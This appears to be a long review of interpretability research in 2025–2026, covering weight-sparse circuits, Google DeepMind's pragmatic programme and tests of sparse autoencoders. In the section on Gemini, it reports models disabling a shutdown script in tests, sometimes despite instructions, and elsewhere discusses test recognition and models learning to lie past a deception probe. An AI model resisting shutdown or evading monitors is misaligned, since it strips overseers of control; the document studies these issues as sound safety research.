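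Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes chose the right word more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. So pruning can build a false mechanism out of the model's parts, although a false mechanism seems to need more nodes than a real one.

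Circuits for real tasks also differed from the original model. In the pronoun task, an attention head attended to the name in the original model but to every token equally in the pruned circuit. Some nodes changed meaning after pruning, including one that distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

The most damaging result concerns sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can predict the final pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules work when the two names differ in gender, as they did in all the examples used for pruning. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced a circuit that used the second rule and so failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it could not have been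 relying on that rule.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but accepts that averages might have given more faithful ones. The pruned models also relied on normalisation to scale up weak signals once most other activity had gone. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger but did not reliably make them generalise better.

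A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits the weights of an already trained model into parts, had seen similar failures. Pruning that selects from many nodes can find a combination to remove whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed testing whether a circuit still works, as a faithful one should, when an adversary switches off whichever discarded nodes make the loss highest.

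Drori's criticism applies to the pruning algorithm, not to sparse training itself. It casts more doubt on the 16-fold figure, which depends on pruning across all the tasks, than on the bracket circuit, whose predictions held in the unpruned model.

### Open tools and later tests

Along with the paper, OpenAI released its sparse models, their circuits and code for viewing them. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced an online viewer on Neuronpedia for the Python model. The viewer shows only the MLP layers, with an automatic label for each neuron and channel, and carries a warning that the work is not yet fully validated. Positive and negative activations can mean different things in this model, so the viewer labels them separately. For example, one MLP unit is strongly negative on the function name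 "sorted" and strongly positive on the keyword "for".

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the prediction most, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify those tokens. The function counted as a description of the weight if restoring the weight only where the function applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. The description also had to hold reliably on text the language model had not seen.

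| Model | Weights at zero | Nonzero MLP weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | about 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | none required | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | none required | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the share of weights with a reliable description rises to about a quarter among those that matter most. Most of the surviving weights still have no reliable description, and a description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

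Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The models had about 416 million weights, including the zeros, and the same depth and width as most of Gao and colleagues' models. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from one that had 75% of its weights at zero. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The overlap between connections was low throughout and sometimes close to chance. These models have more nonzero weights than Gao and colleagues could manage, but they don't solve the scaling problem because they are much less sparse and perform a far narrower task.

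Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons can fire at once instead of how many connections the model has. In *Sparse Transformer*, they trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to fire at a time. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave its prediction, with a median of 12. Within the range they tested, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

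Because the neurons in this model are mostly readable, the team could use them as a reference for judging other tools. A transcoder's output directions matched those of the neurons with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. This supports the choice of transcoders for attribution graphs, although the model was very small and its built-in sparsity resembles what both tools assume.

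A model may not need special training to have usable units. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are already as sparse a basis for circuit tracing as SAE features. But the weights between those neurons are still dense, so researchers have to work out which connections matter for each behaviour.

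## December 2025: Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme and the argument over it

At the start of December 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI published its weight-sparse models, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to lead to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The team calls this approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers had been arguing all year about how far people can understand a large model, and about whether trying to do so is the best use of the time before AGI.

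### How the team chooses its projects

A project begins with a theory of change, an account of how the work could eventually make AGI safer. The researchers use it to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The North Star usually concerns future models, so nobody can work on it directly. Instead, the researchers pick a proxy task that they can define and score on a current model. They consider a proxy task good if succeeding at it would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star.

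In a talk about the change, Nanda said the team chooses projects by applying a series of filters. It starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what seems essential. It then narrows that to what interpretability researchers can do better than other people, and finally to what they can test on today's models.

The comparative advantage he has in mind is broader than interpretability and includes working with activations, investigating at length why a model did something, and finding explanations that nobody had thought of. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, it used the model's internals to control the model rather than explain it. Researchers can also explain a model's behaviour without using its internals, by reading its chain of thought. The team now does both kinds of work.

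Under the programme, researchers are to try the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the chain of thought. They turn to more complicated methods only when these have failed. What counts as simple depends on what a researcher already has. An attribution graph is a standard tool for someone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders.

The team still allows projects that start from curiosity, but with a time limit, ideally two weeks. Researchers then look for an objective test of what they think they have found, even one as modest as predicting the effect of an intervention. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once, then should move on. The test should not depend on interpretability's own concepts. The team gives less weight to a feature whose example texts suggest that it represents "this is a test" than to a vector made from test-related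 prompts that makes a model blackmail people more often.

These rules come largely from the team's regrets about SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 trying to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing how a lower but still substantial error would affect what an SAE could do. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year. The team learned much more once it used SAEs for tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

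A proxy task can be misleading too. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how success on the task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

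### Why Gemini resisted a shutdown

The team illustrates its approach with an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works at a command line, solving maths problems and requesting the next one when it finishes. Its instructions include a warning that the machine will shut down after another request, with some problems still unsolved. The model has access to the shutdown script and sometimes disables it, occasionally even when the prompt explicitly asks it to allow the shutdown.

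This behaviour looks like self-preservation. The researchers' North Star was to be able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is misaligned or has an innocent explanation. Their proxy task was to explain this case well enough to find a small change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour.

Methods that use a model's internals took a lot of resources to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. This suggested that the model was confused. It could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritised the maths. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

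Changing the prompt provided much better evidence than the chain of thought. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, warns that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what happens inside it, and calls for deeper mechanistic checks. The Google DeepMind team used the written reasoning only to form a hypothesis. If Gemini had been trying to preserve itself, it should have kept resisting at least some of the time after the clarification.

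The explanation does not cover every model. Palisade, a research group that had studied the same behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The Google DeepMind team guesses that these models treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle, but cannot check because the models are closed. The researchers would also have had no hypothesis to start from if the model's motives had not appeared in its chain of thought.

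### Other results

Other projects that the team supervised did need access to the model's internals. Two researchers wanted to control what a model learns from finetuning data that has a flaw nobody can remove. In their test task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by finding the directions in activation space that corresponded to the unwanted concept and deleting them during finetuning. The same technique can prevent emergent misalignment.

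Another pair of researchers compared a reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before answering, with the base model its developers had trained it from. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and revisit an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by itself. They guessed that the extra training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack.

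To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers got the idea for this test from their earlier exploration, which the team's rules allow.

The team also searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It found some signs that the model recognised tests, and odd statements such as "My trust in reality is fading". The team says these searches were much less productive until it had a North Star in mind.

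The most practical strand is using probes to monitor deployed models. In a September 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said cost matters so much because a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs for it. A linear probe adds very little cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

Nanda also suggested why the probe had succeeded in the team's harmful-intent study: the model still recognised harmful requests, but the jailbreaks had broken the link between recognising harm and refusing. He cited work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic as evidence that probes also work on frontier models and on serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons. But he did not know how well the good results would hold up in use, because attackers had had little opportunity to try evading probes.

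### A claim about marginal effort

The team claims that one more researcher who shares its goals would probably achieve more by working on proxy tasks, but it does not say that ambitious or curiosity-driven work should stop. It describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says it cannot rule out success. It also says its members disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs.

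A claim of this kind depends on how many people already do each kind of work. It seems to the team that most of the field favours open-ended basic science, partly because researchers enjoy it, though the team finds this hard to judge. It also wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Readers who expect AGI much later have less reason for urgency, but the team thinks frequent feedback would speed up their research too.

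It gives technical reasons for its pessimism about complete understanding:

- SAEs leave large errors, and larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so interference from superposition cannot be the whole explanation.
- When researchers switch off one component of a model, later components often compensate. This is called self-repair, and it makes the results of interventions hard to read.
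- Modern systems sample thousands of tokens and use tools along the way, so their computation is much longer than the single prediction that a circuit explains.
- Models that are easy to interpret by design, such as weight-sparse ones, show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace frontier models.

The team thinks a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability's successes so far came from the clear structure, and the team is prepared to leave much of the tail unexplained.

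### January to September 2025: positions before the announcement

At the beginning of 2025, researchers who would later disagree still shared a research agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and other groups, including both Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. The paper presented the weaknesses of existing methods as problems for further research. Its intended applications included monitoring and auditing AI systems, which also appear in the contents of the journal version.

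The Google DeepMind team's experience with reconstruction error soon suggested that researchers could make steady progress on a technical problem from such a list without finding out whether the tool was useful.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. His main argument is that a deceptive model will behave well when people examine it, so its behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. Researchers therefore need something like a brain scan for AI, he argues, and he would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable one within five to ten years.

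Amodei also thought that AI comparable to a country of geniuses could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. To gain time, he called for more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He believed even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covered a few percent at most.

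The Google DeepMind team's case against complete reverse-engineering does not refute Amodei's goal, because a scan that finds most problems does not require complete understanding. His target date is doubtful, because SAE features explained little of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsteered behaviour in Anthropic's audit later in 2025.

The harshest criticism came a month after Amodei's essay, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that studying such systems from their smallest parts up seldom works; meteorologists, for example, do not track individual molecules.

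Their most precise argument is that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation will tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones, because no simple rule gives the right answer for them.

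Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but a 2020 paper found that some of them hardly changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A 2021 study found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

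Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, disputes that interpretability's record is so poor. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he lists cases in which interpretability improved AI systems. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved transformers that process images. These cases show that interpretability has had practical results, but not that anyone can understand a whole model.

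The compression argument is also limited to explanations of everything a model does. A question about one behaviour may have a short answer even if the whole model has no short description. For example, the weight-sparse circuit that closes quotation marks has 12 nodes. Whether the behaviours that matter for safety have such short answers remains open. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it a mere assumption that models reason in steps a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They call this a hypothesis, and both it and its denial need evidence from real models.

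As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifying or suppressing them to change behaviour. This is close to the steering vectors and probes that the Google DeepMind team now tries first. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree more with Nanda about funding. They want the field to receive less money and attention, whereas he says that his change of mind is no reason to scale it down.

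The joint overview of circuit tracing that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published in August 2025 also compares models to living things, but its conclusion is more hopeful. In a section on the state of the field, Lindsey, Nanda and Tom McGrath of Goodfire wrote that biologists use different theories for molecules, organs and ecosystems, and that interpretability will likewise need a patchwork of methods. Some will involve only observing behaviour, which is how researchers discovered emergent misalignment. Others will involve examining internals, for example to find out whether a model really plans or only appears to.

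Months before the December announcement, two leading researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed on a fairly pragmatic position. They thought the field's existing "microscopes" were imperfect but already good enough to answer many important questions, and they hoped researchers would put more effort into using them. The overview that reports their view also gives the main objection, that attribution graphs explain only single prompts and error nodes often hide the circuit.

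By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda saw a large chance that interpretability would be what he called a "medium big deal", whereas a few years earlier he had seen a small chance that it would be an enormous success. He no longer hoped for a guarantee that a model was not deceptive. Researchers would have to understand so much of the model that no deception could go undetected, and he did not expect them to get that far. He did not expect any other method to give that guarantee either, since it would be like promising that a particular person will never betray anyone.

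Wiblin, the programme's host, suggested as a rough figure that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. However, the missed concepts may include a deceptive thought. Nanda's answer is to combine several imperfect methods that fail in different ways.

One of his favourite pieces of evidence was the auditing game. One of the teams with access to an SAE won, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. This is encouraging for SAEs, but it also suggests that the result depended a lot on who was using them.

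### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, replied to the pragmatic turn within a week. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares pragmatic methods to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time, which gives only a little information per experiment and can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong, and Gao expects mechanistic understanding to do the same for hard questions such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

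He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He compares working without that understanding to switching settings in a broken program until it happens to run again.

Gao agrees with the Google DeepMind team that research needs feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature should fire, putting the predicted activations into the model and seeing whether the model's performance suffers. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing, a test that Gao's own sparse circuits do not fully pass.

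Gao says that every method currently scores zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually raise the standard. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that full understanding is far away.

As evidence of progress, Gao points to a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. The circuit described in that study contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be interpretable, whereas the earlier researchers studied GPT-2 as it was.

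Weight-sparse training cannot scale to frontier models, but Gao hopes that fully understanding a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns that make a GPT-2-sized model easier to understand. The Google DeepMind team doubts that small models are a good place to explore, because their peculiarities may not carry over to larger ones. Finding the same patterns in both small and large models could settle the question.

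A reader of Gao's post pressed him on what "full understanding" means. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, the reader argued, nobody can hold that much detail in mind. If the person may look up details as needed, they can't be certain of an answer until someone has shown that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. If the aim is just to give much more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do, self-repair makes even that hard, and the reader wondered why anyone should still call such a modest aim ambitious. But the reader liked most of the research Gao described and wanted the field to keep doing it.

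Another reader made what may be the best argument for the ambitious side. Pragmatic methods usually find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to improve the model. Suppose developers have a probe that detects lying, and they keep adjusting a model until the probe no longer detects any. They may end up with an honest model, or with one that lies in a way the probe misses. The more they rely on the signal, the stronger the pressure towards lies that the probe misses.

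According to this argument, every pragmatic method can work only up to a point. People who understood what caused the lying could fix the cause, and their understanding might be harder to evade. The reader judged current ambitious projects by whether they might succeed with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, rather than by what they can do now.

### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

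Commenting on the Google DeepMind team's announcement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chooses projects. He thinks that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

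The team had expected this objection and conceded part of it. It agrees that the most valuable discoveries may well come from undirected work, and it wants some of the field to do it. But a researcher can follow a difficult idea for months whether or not it is good, and the hard part is telling which ideas are good. The team describes the two-week limit as a time to check, after which someone with fresh ideas may decide to continue. The historical examples, such as mechanics, are also selective, because people forget most of the curiosity that led nowhere.

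The team's own account contains an example that better supports Ngo's argument. Lindsey's group at Anthropic uses objective tasks mainly to confirm its findings at the end. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. They found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the character, and only then arrived at a concrete task, making a model more resistant to jailbreaks by keeping its activation along that direction high.

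The Google DeepMind team accepts that this project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task. It attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and to early access to new frontier models, where much is left to discover. Most researchers lack that access, so the team does not think they should relax its rules in the same way.

Ngo complained more broadly that much of AI safety research had given up on solving the central problem and settled for small improvements. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that methods such as monitoring chains of thought could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Ngo then clarified that he did not regard pragmatic interpretability as one of the worst cases. He doubts that engineering without deeper understanding reliably reduces risk, while Shah expects such work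 to reduce risk substantially overall, even if some of it backfires.

Another participant objected to the appeal to curiosity, arguing that curiosity about intelligence had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people and so might not be a safe guide for safety research.

### When the score replaces the explanation

A further objection, from 2026, is that proxy tasks, though useful, will change what counts as progress. Research on a model's internals can succeed by teaching people how the model works or by improving a result, such as how often a monitor catches deception, and it may do one without the other. A steering vector may stop a model from recognising tests although nobody knows why it works. Researchers may also explain a mechanism correctly without finding a method that beats a simple prompt at any task.

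Pragmatic interpretability is meant to produce both better scores and insight. But scores are easier to see and compare, so over time researchers may use them to choose which projects to continue. That would put methods that use model internals at a disadvantage, because they take more resources than competing methods that use only prompts and outputs. Researchers could improve scores more slowly than ordinary engineers while learning less than they would have from basic science.

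The Google DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. The auditing game does this, and the shutdown study tested an explanation by predicting the effect of a new prompt. The team also asks for different evidence depending on what a project contributes. A new method has to beat simpler ones, but a claim to understand something only has to produce a nontrivial prediction that comes true.

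The joint overview by Lindsey and colleagues had suggested going further by using a set of models that hide increasingly complex secrets, and by measuring how long investigators take to explain a strange behaviour correctly. Such tests would reduce the conflict between the two kinds of success, but for most behaviours of a frontier model, nobody knows the correct explanation to score an answer against.

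### Which disagreements are about facts

The factual question is how much of a large model people can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott think people can understand very little of it at the level of mechanisms. The Google DeepMind team thinks people can understand the clear structure but perhaps not the long tail, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks already contain explanations that people can extract. Experiments can narrow this disagreement. If circuits from sparse models passed causal scrubbing and also appeared in ordinary models, the case for full understanding would be much stronger. The case would be weaker, at least for dictionary-based methods, if reconstruction errors stayed large however much researchers improved their dictionaries.

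Gao and the Google DeepMind team are closer on whether full understanding is possible than their public positions suggest. Gao writes that it may be impossible, and the team writes that it may be possible. They disagree mainly about how long a line of research should continue without a practical result, and about whether methods that work on today's models will work on later ones.

Expectations about AGI affect the answer, but short timelines can favour either approach. Someone who expects AGI in three years has good reason to prefer methods that auditors can use now. But if AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves, ambitious projects that would take people ten years might take far less, and early work on them would be useful preparation. The team accepts that its work would be less attractive to anyone who expects AGI to be very different from today's language models, but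 says the same of almost all experimental safety research.

Both sides have named results that would count as success. Amodei has set 2027 as the date for his goal. The Google DeepMind team says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked on an important proxy task where simpler methods had failed.

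## February 2026: sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Using an SAE's features to understand a model assumes that the features reflect structure the model learned in training. The comparisons with probes and prompting left open whether they do, because an SAE can recover such structure and still lose to a linear probe. An SAE can also be useful without recovering it, for example by helping an auditor find a fault in a dataset.

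Researchers have mostly evaluated SAEs with indirect scores, such as how accurately a language model can describe each feature. A score of 0.9 means little without knowing what an SAE would score if there were nothing learned to find. To measure this random baseline, researchers replace something that training produced, in either the language model or the SAE, with random values and repeat the evaluation. If the score falls sharply, the replaced part mattered. If it barely changes, an ordinary SAE's high score is no evidence that it found learned features, although it may have found some. Some saliency maps had already failed a similar check.

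### SAEs trained on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions kept the trained token embeddings, and others were random throughout. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

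For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, using texts that activated each one. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. This is consistent with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found different scores for a trained one-layer model and a random one.

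A random network can produce describable features because text is already sparse, in the sense that any one word or concept is usually absent. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. Experiments on toy data suggested that random layers might even make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

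They also found a difference that the description scores did not show. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, where features mostly responded to one token or a few. SAEs on trained models therefore seem to find more abstract features, but a feature for one word is at least as easy to describe. The researchers first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to identify the metrics as the problem.

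### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

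Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is evidence against the hope that scaling up SAEs would eventually produce a complete list of features. Older SAEs with a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs.

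Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had no clear relation to it. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. They also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so features may match across its layers partly because of the shared seed.

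A follow-up from June 2026 makes the instability look less damaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues) found that the features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones are mostly rare, respond to surface patterns in the text and have little effect individually. In synthetic data, the SAEs recovered the same small subspaces each time but divided them up differently. For example, many pairs of axes describe the same plane equally well, so two SAEs can find the same plane but share neither axis. In that case the plane is real, but the labels on the individual features depend partly on the seed.

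### Recovering features that are known in advance

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic activations whose true features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions f₁, f₂, … in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + …

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so they had the right size and sparsity from the start.

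The researchers tested TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. For each true feature, the researchers found the most similar direction in the SAE. They also measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations of 20 directions come fairly close to any activation. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without using the right directions.

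The second dataset had a few common features and many rare ones, as language models seem to have. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages depend heavily on how often the researchers made each feature active. The most common feature was active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million. Under that distribution, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE could therefore miss most of the features and still capture most of the activity in the data. This doesn't help an auditor who is looking for something rare. The uneven distribution also doesn't explain the results on the first dataset, where all features were equally common.

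### SAEs with random parts

The same researchers then trained SAEs on real language models, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features. Alongside the ordinary SAEs, they trained three versions with a random component:

- **Frozen decoder.** They gave each feature a random direction and never changed it, so training could adjust only when the feature fired.
- **Frozen encoder.** They fixed the encoder's weights at random, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
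- **Soft-frozen decoder.** They let the random directions move, but only as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They added the soft-frozen version after noticing that an ordinary SAE reached most of its final reconstruction quality in the first 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to where they started.

To score interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o mini describe 200 features per SAE. A second copy then used each description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The probing test used the one feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. In the editing test, the researchers replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its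 people speak French.

The paper's headline comparisons are 0.87 for a random version against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each pair uses whichever random version did best on that test, and no single version did best on all of them. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
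|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen version equalled the ordinary SAE on editing, and it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. But a direction can be useful without matching a feature. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell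 to 0.68.

The frozen-decoder baseline was also only partly random. Its encoder could still learn when each feature should fire, which is the only information probing uses. The researchers drew the decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's real activations, so these directions tended to lie along those in which the activations vary most.

The random versions came close to ordinary SAEs more often than they equalled them. In 30 comparisons across two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21, at editing in 20 and at reconstruction in all 30. Some of the close editing results are uninformative. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect scores about 0.5. Ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B.

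In the probing test, an ordinary SAE beat guessing by 0.22 and one with random directions by 0.19. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any given concept by chance.

### Is the fault in the SAEs or in the metrics?

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. A random version can score well either because the ordinary SAE learned little or because the test cannot detect what it learned. The TopK results show how hard it is to tell which explanation is right. Random versions of TopK also did well on Gemma, and the researchers infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple set-up. But if the tests on real models cannot distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, TopK could have recovered many of Gemma's features without the scores showing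 it.

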